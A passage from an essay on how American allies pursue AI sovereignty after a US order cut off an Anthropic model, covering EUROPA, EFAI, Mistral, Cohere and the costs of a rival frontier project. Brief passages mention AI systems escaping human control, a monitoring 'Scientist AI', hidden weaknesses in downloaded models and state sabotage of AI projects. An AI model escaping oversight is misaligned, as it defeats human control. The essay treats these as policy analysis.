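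EUROPA's prize is the use of up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's public supercomputers for one year. The competition must have begun before the cut-off, although the announcement came a week after it and looked like a reply, because companies could not have prepared bids and had them judged in seven days.

Uljan Sharka, who runs Domyn, argues that training a top model takes much less computing power than answering hundreds of millions of chatbot users, according to Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект* ("The Ferrari of artificial intelligence"). If he is right, Europe can save money by publishing the model and letting users pay to run it. A hospital or ministry with its own copy would also be safe from the kind of order that switched off Fable 5, but it would have to buy the hardware. A European government that wanted all its citizens to have a capable chatbot would still have to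 pay the larger cost of running one for them.

Aicentral objects that the EU has no fallback if EUROPA fails. Choosing one winner carries that risk, but Europe's experience with rockets suggests that spreading the work can be worse. The Europa launcher failed under divided management, while Ariane succeeded with the French space agency in charge. Domyn has less backing than the French agency had in 1973, though it has built a model with 260 billion parameters. Domyn uses Nvidia chips, and its investors include the Abu Dhabi company G42.

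### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at a summit in Paris. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They plan a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial resources. Private partners have pledged €800 million of this over five years. The two named partners are AMD, an American chip company, and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl.

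Libnanews reported that the companies' €800 million combines funding, computing time and help from engineers. Even if the whole €1 billion were cash, it would equal about 0.03% of one year's French GDP, compared with roughly 0.2% for the planned budget of the first Ariane rocket.

The seven governments may also provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years from public computing centres. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains most AI models, so this would equal about 11,400 chips running day and night. The Élysée wrote that the countries were "planning" to provide the hours. Libnanews and an article in the Polish newspaper Super Express, *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, describe the offer as still under study, and Super Express treats 100 million as a maximum. Libnanews adds that the most demanding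 experiments need many processors in one place. If the hours came from machines scattered across the seven countries, researchers could still be unable to run those experiments.

Reports disagree about the laboratory's purpose. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says it will work on "frontier AI models", which suggests a European competitor to Anthropic. The Élysée describes the work under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". According to Libnanews, the research will include models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action, as well as new training methods, simulation and tools for scientists.

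The founders' account is better evidence than a short news summary, and the two are consistent if "frontier" means the frontier of research. EFAI is a speculative effort to develop a successor to today's language models. It could give Europe a lead in a new kind of AI, but would be of little use to a European company that lost access to an American model next year. The laboratory is due to start work only in the second quarter of 2027, and its management will choose the first projects.

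Of these programmes, the cut-off is most likely to have influenced EFAI, because it was launched almost six months later. But its research agenda makes a direct link less convincing, since a government that wanted to replace Fable 5 would have ordered a better language model. The Élysée said EFAI would support research that takes too long for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities, which would have been a reasonable case for it before June too.

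American export controls apply to AMD's advanced chips, so if relations worsened, Washington could stop EFAI from getting new ones. The Biden administration's 2025 rule would have rationed such chips to Poland, one of the laboratory's seven founders. But AMD's part in EFAI does not give Washington control of the laboratory, since researchers could keep using chips they already had.

Eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, announced their own joint AI projects at the same summit. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported that the projects might yield up to €150 billion a year. That figure is a hoped-for benefit to business, so it should not be added to the funding for EFAI.

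### Cohere, Mistral and LawZero

Canada has backed a single company more heavily than any EU programme has. In December 2024 its government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, and in 2026 it followed with a stake of up to C$1.6 billion. Many of Cohere's customers want a model they can run on their own machines, and a government worried about being cut off would want the same. Cohere does not try to match the largest American models on every task.

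Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer of language models, in April 2026, two months before the cut-off. Aicentral wondered whether Aleph Alpha would keep its commitments to European sovereignty under a foreign owner, and pointed out that private investors eventually want to sell. Canada's stake may help with the latter problem, since a government can refuse an American offer that a venture capital fund would accept. For Germany, the merger replaces a small national champion with a share in a larger Canadian one. The two countries must trust each other for this to work, but neither has to build everything itself. The Schwarz group, which is helping to pay for EFAI, was already a large investor in Aleph Alpha.

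Canada and Germany have also funded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Bengio thinks AI systems that pursue goals of their own could escape human control. LawZero is trying to build what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and could check whether another system's actions were dangerous. This would help allies use AI built by others more safely, but would not replace it.

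Mistral, based in Paris, is the strongest European developer of language models. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025. Aicentral put Mistral's value at $13.7 billion in early 2026 and reported that the company borrowed $830 million that February for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. If the chips are comparable, that is more computing power than EFAI would get from 100 million GPU-hours a year.

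In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. EUROPA's planned model is smaller, but parameter count is a poor guide to quality, and EUROPA promises better coverage of Europe's less common languages. Mistral already had its funding, its chips and this model before the June order, which strengthened its sales argument.

### Britain, Japan and South Korea

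The main British, Japanese and South Korean programmes also predate the cut-off. Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million to invest in British companies and help them get data and computing power. It also opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and planned to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. None of these is a state programme to build a British frontier model. Britain's strongest AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is in London but belongs to an American company, so an American order could apply to its models too.

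Japan chose to back something closer to a national champion. In late 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government would spend about 1 trillion yen (over $6 billion) over five years, starting in the 2026 financial year, to support a new company that would develop a large domestic model. SoftBank and other Japanese firms were also reported to be backing the company. The programme is several times the size of EFAI and has a more conventional aim.

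South Korea has been the most methodical. In August 2025 its government picked five teams to build national models, gave them chips and data, and set regular contests to eliminate the weaker ones. Naver, the country's largest internet company, lost its place in January 2026 partly because its model used a component from Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba. The judges wanted models that Korean engineers had trained from scratch. That was a stricter test of independence than Britain applied when it adopted an American warhead design, or than South Korea applied when it put American engines in its fighter.

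The Korean effort still needs American hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and four of the country's largest companies, over twenty times as many as it would take to provide EFAI's GPU-hours. Most of the chips will go to companies for uses such as factories and cars, so the total is not a measure of the national model programme's size. But they give South Korea a large stock of computing power that Washington could not easily take back.

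### Spending without independence

Some critics think that most European spending will leave the dependence in place. Three days after the cut-off, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argued in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* that European AI companies are so entangled with American ones that increasing supply and demand cannot separate them and may tie them closer together. Their main example is Lovable, a Stockholm start-up worth $6.6 billion that lets people build websites and apps by chatting with an AI.

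Lovable sends its users' requests to models made by Anthropic and Google and pays those companies for each request. If an American order switched their models off, Lovable would have to find others. Anthropic has also apparently tried out an app builder of its own, so it may become a competitor. Google's investment arm led Lovable's latest funding round. Part of any European subsidy or government contract for Lovable would therefore go to California.

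This is a strong objection to the view, popular in Brussels, that Europe can prosper by building products on top of other people's models. It is weaker against EUROPA and Mistral, whose models a company like Lovable could run itself. Kaltheuner and Saari accept that a start-up could in theory switch to open models once these are as good as the American ones, but they think switching would be hard, partly because the start-up's suppliers want to make it hard. If Washington kept American models switched off for months, that would test whether start-ups could switch, but in June most users only had to wait.

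### Chinese models and an invitation to Anthropic

Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Virkkunen proposing that the EU persuade Anthropic to move its headquarters to Europe in return for legal certainty, capital and access to the European market. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the idea unrealistic, partly because the company is patriotic and the Trump administration would retaliate. Anthropic would also have to move its models out of the United States, and the Commerce Department could treat that as an export and refuse a licence.

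Chinese companies are more practical alternative suppliers. Several publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The investor Xiaoyin Qu, whom The Decoder cites, argues that European companies could host Chinese models on their own chips and adapt them with their own data without giving up control. An ally could do this immediately and at little cost, whereas EUROPA's model does not yet exist.

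Users of Chinese models would be somewhat behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. The lag hardly matters for many uses, and Anthropic said Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws behind the June order. It would matter more in cybersecurity if attackers had the newest models and defenders did not.

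The comparison also depends on which American models Washington withdraws. If it cut off older models as well as the newest ones, a Chinese model seven months behind would be the best one many allies could get.

The Decoder warns that relying on Chinese models would replace one dependency with another, because their makers could change the licences or stop publishing their best work. That risk applies only to future models. A copy that a European company has already downloaded will keep working, whereas Fable 5 did not on 12 June. China could leave Europe with an ageing model but could not switch it off, so this dependence is milder than dependence on American models.

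A downloaded model may carry political bias or hidden weaknesses from its training, and a company that hosts it cannot easily find them. Italy and the Czech Republic have restricted remote use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek but allow copies that run locally, according to Money.bg. These restrictions protect users' data but cannot guarantee that the model is trustworthy.

### Rules instead of rivals

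Some middle powers, countries with substantial technical ability but less than the United States or China, want to agree on rules for AI as well as build it. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (giant cloud companies). The following month, Canada and Germany agreed to cooperate more closely on AI and other technologies.

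Declarations with more signatories have achieved less. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including France, Canada and Japan, signed a statement in Paris calling for open, inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later the United States joined a declaration in New Delhi that contained only voluntary commitments. Neither text required the United States to consult its allies before withdrawing a model, and four months after the New Delhi declaration it withdrew one without consulting them.

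The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By December 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. On this view, an ally that builds its own frontier model joins a dangerous race it will probably lose, and weakens its case for asking the others to stop.

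The argument is much stronger against a crash programme to build superintelligence than against what allies are funding. EUROPA's model is for translation, office work and public services, and LawZero aims to make AI safer. Rules would have kept Fable 5 running in June only if the United States had accepted them, and a country with no models of its own has little to offer in return. Allies have some of the leverage Leicht wants them to use, such as ASML's chip-making machines, but at Évian they had not threatened to withhold anything.

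## Would allies shut out of a state AI project build a rival?

The June cut-off lasted 18 days and left Anthropic's older models running. A state AI project that kept its models for American use would shut allies out more completely, because they would have no earlier version to fall back on and no company eager to sell them the next one. A rival here means allied models about as capable as the project's own, which is far more than EUROPA or EFAI is trying to build.

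### The case that they would

American companies design the most advanced AI chips but cannot make them without allies. ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and South Korean and Japanese companies supply memory, materials and equipment. Belfield points out that many of these steps depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each internationally controlled good with both nuclear and civilian uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

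He argues that excluded allies could combine this supply chain with British and Canadian researchers and with cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia, and withhold all of it from the Americans. Even if their rival project failed, the American one would lose ground to China, so Washington would have a reason to let the allies in.

Belfield still calls this a second-best plan, since the allies would much rather pay to join an American project. He also sees a serious weakness in it, because East Asian allies depend on the United States to defend them against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw that protection, they would have to defend themselves or rely on British or French nuclear weapons, and he finds both options doubtful.

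Leicht estimates that a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Of that, $275–300 billion would buy and house about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. He allows $65 billion for a staff of about 3,000, including compensation for the shares that researchers would forfeit by leaving American companies. Another $80 billion would go on measures to keep voters' support, such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. He describes these measures as effectively bribes. He admits that his numbers might be far off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

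He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the members most likely to join at short notice. Their combined GDP is about $25 trillion, so the project would cost them around 0.5% of GDP a year. That is slightly more than the 0.4% Hendrycks and colleagues give for the Manhattan Project, and about half the share France spent on its nuclear force at the peak. But the total would be about twenty times Galileo's cost as a share of GDP. Governments would have to see frontier AI as something like a nuclear deterrent before spending that much on it.

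A rival might be able to hire researchers excluded from a secret American project. Belfield notes that many secure government sites employ only citizens, and he expects such rules to hurt recruitment at AI laboratories. Foreign researchers who lost their jobs would know how the best models were made, just as the British scientists who came home from Los Alamos understood implosion. Leicht considers hiring such people a more or less legal form of industrial espionage, but warns that it may soon stop working because laboratories increasingly keep each team's secrets from the others.

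Other writers have suggested European precedents for pooling. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) proposed an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would train open models and give them away as shared infrastructure. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, preferred the Eurofighter, for which several governments pooled their orders. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, see Galileo as a close parallel. They write that when one state controls a service everyone depends on, even its friends build duplicates because they can never fully believe its assurances.

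### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

The computing time that seven European governments may give EFAI shows how far allies are from the frontier. They have discussed 100 million GPU-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips running without a break. Suppose that each is an Nvidia H100, which can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and that training uses 40% of this speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The year's total is then:

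100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP)

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A year of EFAI's hours would therefore provide less than a third of that compute, and Grok 4 was already 17 months old when the initiative launched.

The calculation generously assumes that every hour goes into a single training run, with none left for experiments. But it also assumes H100s, which date from 2022, and Blackwell chips are a little over twice as fast. Using them would raise the total to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and lower-precision arithmetic could push it past the compute used to train Grok 4. Frontier training runs are growing too, however, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that one of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030. That is about 700 times what the H100s could do in a year.

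EFAI is also small by the standard of current AI spending. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, so the 11,400 chips that EFAI's hours represent would cost roughly $340–570 million. According to Shamir, Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the cost of EFAI's chips every 8 to 14 days. Leicht's project would need about 260 times as many chips as EFAI's hours represent.

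A more hopeful essay, published by the OECD, concedes that no mid-sized country can match the largest American data centres, but proposes that several could reach the frontier by coordinating the machines they own or plan. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and the EU planned five gigafactories with more than 100,000 each. Together, the five gigafactories would roughly equal one existing American cluster, xAI's Colossus 2, which Woodward and Rogoyski say has about 550,000 chips. Shamir reports that the EU has since scaled its plans down.

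### The case that they would not

Leicht's budget comes to $125 billion a year. Meta alone is investing that much in 2026, according to Shamir, and its models still do not match those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) estimates that the large American technology companies' capital spending for the year is over $700 billion. The allies could raise the full $125 billion and still fall short. They would also have to keep increasing their spending, because the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

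Most of the money allies spent on a rival project would go to Nvidia, whose exports Washington can restrict. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70% of projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Governments that build their own data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually still buy American chips.

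Delay would also hurt the allies more than it did in earlier cases. Europe took 11 years to get from NASA's first answer on Symphonie to a flight of Ariane, but the task of reaching geostationary orbit had not changed in that time. Leicht thinks a well-run AI project might deploy a frontier model within two years of starting, but expects this to help "for about three months". Modern laboratories also use AI agents to write and run much of their code. The rival would have to rent American agents at first, and an order like the one in June could cut off its access.

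Washington could bargain with the coalition's members one at a time. Leicht expects it to offer a close ally such as Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. West Germany's interest in a European rocket similarly declined when it had the chance to work on the American Shuttle. Leicht also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join in the first place. He would require governments to commit most of their contributions in advance and lose their stake if they left early.

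But he doesn't expect any of this to happen, and offers his plan partly to show what serious sovereignty would require. Leicht argues instead, in *Import Imperatives*, that middle powers cannot build frontier AI and should not try. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also considers independence unattainable and recommends small partnerships between countries with different strengths.

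Much cheaper substitutes exist for many purposes. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimated that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable national model on H100s for $8–14 million. Woodward and Rogoyski think a state could run capable open or licensed models on its own hardware, for government and essential services, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Canada and Japan stopped short of building when they had an acceptable substitute. An ally that could cover most of its needs for a thousandth of Leicht's budget would find it hard to justify spending the rest.

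### Who could stop whose chips?

Each side could interrupt the other's supply of chips, but an American block would take effect sooner. If Washington blocked Nvidia's exports, a new allied project would have almost no chips to train its models on. If the Dutch government blocked exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, TSMC's existing factories would keep running for a time and American data centres would keep the chips they had. The shortage would come when chipmakers tried to expand, or sooner if ASML also stopped servicing the machines it had already sold.

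South Korean memory makers and TSMC could hurt the American project sooner, but South Korea and Taiwan most need American protection. The Netherlands is safer, but any pressure it applied through ASML would take longer to work. ASML also makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, and American export rules can cover foreign products that rely on American technology.

In Leicht's version of the threat, the coalition would cut off machines and materials only if Washington blocked chip sales to the coalition's project. The allies would not have to win a trade war, because Nvidia, which needs those supplies and has influence with the Trump administration, would then argue for leaving the project alone. American officials might agree if they expected the project to fail anyway.

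This could protect the rival during its first year or two. But the better its models became, the more reason American security officials would have to cut off its supply of chips despite the consequences. Leicht also admits that the allies would be using up leverage that could have gotten them access to American models.

### Where the historical parallel breaks down

Britain's ten or so atomic bombs in 1955 were far inferior to the American arsenal, but each could still destroy a city. An AI model that trails the frontier still translates documents as well as it did before a better one appeared. In cybersecurity, though, defenders have to compete with whatever model the attacker uses. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests that British and American government bodies ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a leading open Chinese model. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, it reached step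 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

A second test used 41 recent flaws in a component of web browsers. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target with any of them, while the best closed models succeeded with an average of 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller gap. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a trailing model gives defenders a minimum of protection but does not make them equal to attackers.

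Leicht thinks a trailing model is worth even less as a response to refusal, because it would do little to make up for losing access to AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage, and allies that still have access are better off importing. The June cut-off fell between these two cases. Access stopped for almost three weeks and then returned, and a slightly worse domestic model would have been useful throughout. But Mistral's models or a downloaded Chinese one could have filled that gap. Only a long refusal would justify spending hundreds of billions, and that is when a trailing model would be least adequate.

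A hosted AI model is also easier to withdraw than the earlier technologies. Britain could still fire the Trident missiles in its submarines if Washington objected, but Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 the day the order arrived. Woodward and Rogoyski contrast this with Cold War export controls, which covered machines and blueprints rather than a running service. An ally that holds a model's weights and enough chips to run it avoids the risk of being cut off this way, even if it does not know how to build the model.

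Some of the nuclear comparison holds. In 1946 Britain understood how to design a bomb but lacked plutonium. An excluded ally would similarly be able to learn many of the methods for training a model from published papers or by hiring people who know them, but it would lack the chips. France got its nuclear material by mining uranium and building the Pierrelatte enrichment plant. No group of allies could replace Nvidia's designs as directly. South Korea has start-ups that design AI chips, but they make far fewer than 3 million of them. Theft is a shortcut with no nuclear equivalent, because a spy who copied the finished weights would have the whole model, while one who copied a bomb's blueprint still needed the plutonium.

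Washington could obstruct an AI rival more effectively than it obstructed France, because computers are the main input to a frontier model. They were only one input to the French bomb, and its designers got by with smaller computers after Washington refused them larger ones in 1965. Pressure on Nvidia would be closer to Washington's pressure on South Korea's foreign suppliers in the 1970s.

Allies may also be easier to refuse than China. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, recalls that the Trump administration relaxed limits on Nvidia chip sales to China in 2025 because it feared losing the market to China's Huawei. Europe has no equivalent supplier, so American officials would risk less by restricting sales there. Chips an ally had already bought would keep working, which is a reason to buy early, but they would be outdated within a few years.

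Because of these differences, excluded allies are unlikely to build a frontier rival unless the refusal lasts for years and Nvidia is still free to sell them chips. They would more probably run their own models that trail the frontier, use open models, and bargain for whatever else they need.

### A company's models and a government's

The company whose models allies lost in June made concessions to the government to regain its foreign customers. Nobody inside a state project would have lost sales in the same way, so the 18 days are a poor guide to how long such a project would shut allies out. It would probably be much longer.

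A government might still choose to share. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, an article in AI Frontiers, argues that much depends on how AI turns out to be valuable. If it mainly strengthens armies, a great power can keep its best systems to itself. If it mainly raises economic output, the owner benefits only by spreading it through the economy and ideally to allies. The article also describes a middle course in which allies get access on exclusive terms in return for natural resources or manufacturing. With atomic energy, the United States withheld weapons designs but sold fuel for civil reactors.

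A state project would also need private investment. *The AI Balance of Power*, a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. If the project worked through contracts with AI companies, as Kuiken expected, those companies would want to keep selling abroad. The June order shows that Washington can overrule them, but not that it would keep doing so for years.

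### Safety and racing

Belfield worries that a national project would alarm other states into racing, and that racing developers would take shortcuts on safety and security. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues more broadly that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Both focus mainly on the United States and China. An allied rival would add a third competitor, but if it were two years behind, it would put little pressure on the Americans to hurry. A rival that had nearly caught up, partly by restricting the American project's supply of chips, would be more useful to its owners, but it would also put much more pressure on the Americans and make the race more dangerous.

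A rival project would also make it harder to stop AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that concentrating development in one national project could simplify a later decision to slow down or halt, because fewer developers would have to agree. A second project would add several governments to that decision, each with money already committed. It would also create another set of model weights that could be stolen. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and a new laboratory spread over several countries would struggle to do better quickly.

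There is also a reasonable safety argument for a rival. Belfield fears that a single government controlling the most advanced AI could use it to undermine democracy. A second project would limit that power and give its owners something to offer in negotiations over safety limits. But allies inside an American project could also restrain it, since they would learn when training runs were planned and could threaten to leave. Belfield prefers that arrangement because it provides some oversight without starting another race.

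### Sabotage, threats and delay

Some writers expect excluded states to attack an American project rather than copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state facing another's bid for AI dominance may sabotage it, through cyberattacks that degrade training runs or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also warns that China might threaten sabotage to deter an American project. Belfield argues that an adversary that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten escalating coercion.

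These arguments are about rivals, and they apply poorly to allies. Japan would not bomb a data centre in Texas while American troops were helping to defend Japan. No refused ally in the earlier cases attacked the American programme, although some British and French leaders thought their country's standing as a great power was at stake. If AI threatened to make every other state powerless, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, allied governments might consider covert sabotage, but they would risk losing their main source of protection.

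Commercial obstruction is more plausible. The Dutch government could use export licensing to stop ASML's machines from being serviced, which would slow an American project without any violence. Leicht also suggests in *The Awareness Gap* that countries with little to gain from AI may try to slow its progress. They could restrict American companies' access to their markets or campaign for an international limit on training runs. Washington would find it hard to tell whether such an ally was worried about safety, trying to gain time, or both.

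### Access instead of a rival

Washington could remove much of allies' motive to build a rival by credibly promising them access. Woodward and Rogoyski want standing assurances with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the United States breaks them. They also propose that allied cybersecurity agencies and operators of essential services keep their access when everyone else loses it. Lutnick's June list of approved organisations shows this is practical, although it named only American institutions.

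The EU has already asked for such a promise. Reiners writes that Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, made guaranteed access to chips and models his main request when he went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but returned without even an informal promise. The EU did receive informal assurances that membership would not oblige it to copy American controls on equipment such as ASML's, so it kept its best source of leverage but got nothing for it.

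Allies lost access to the models under the June order, even though it was apparently not meant to coerce them. Reiners thinks European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown because Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies. He may be right about coercion, but his argument doesn't cover cutoffs made for other reasons.

Shamir proposes that Europe host the data centres American AI companies need, so that a refusal would hurt those companies too. Hosting would give them a stronger reason to lobby for Europe, but it would not have prevented the June cut-off, because Anthropic had to obey the order wherever its servers were. The United Arab Emirates went further and accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips and a planned five-gigawatt campus. Chatham House presents this as a strategic choice rather than a surrender,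 but the Emirates still lost Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else.

In Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World*, Jaxson Khan advises Canada to copy the Netherlands, which has no frontier AI laboratory but is home to ASML, a company that the chip supply chain depends on. He suggests, among other things, that Canada test AI systems for foreign governments and banks. A foreign government could replace a testing service much more easily than a chipmaker could replace ASML, so testing would give other countries a reason to consult Canada but wouldn't let Canada insist on its demands.

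For a joint project, Belfield describes two ways of giving partners the finished model. They could use it over the internet from a central site, which protects it from theft but lets Washington cut them off. Or the project could send the model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, under monitoring to prevent copying, much as an enrichment plant ships fuel to nuclear power stations. That would resemble the Polaris sale, which put the missiles in British submarines. It would also give China more places to steal the weights from, so the Americans would probably demand strict security in return.

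The legal form of a promise would also matter. Congress overrode Roosevelt's wartime promises to Britain, which most members did not know about. An exemption letter from a commerce secretary would be at least as fragile. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but even the Mutual Defence Agreement lets each government decide what to share. An ally that held the weights would still need American consent for the next version. Congress would also have to avoid repeating the "substantial progress" clause of 1958, because giving the best access to allies with their own frontier models would encourage other allies to build them.
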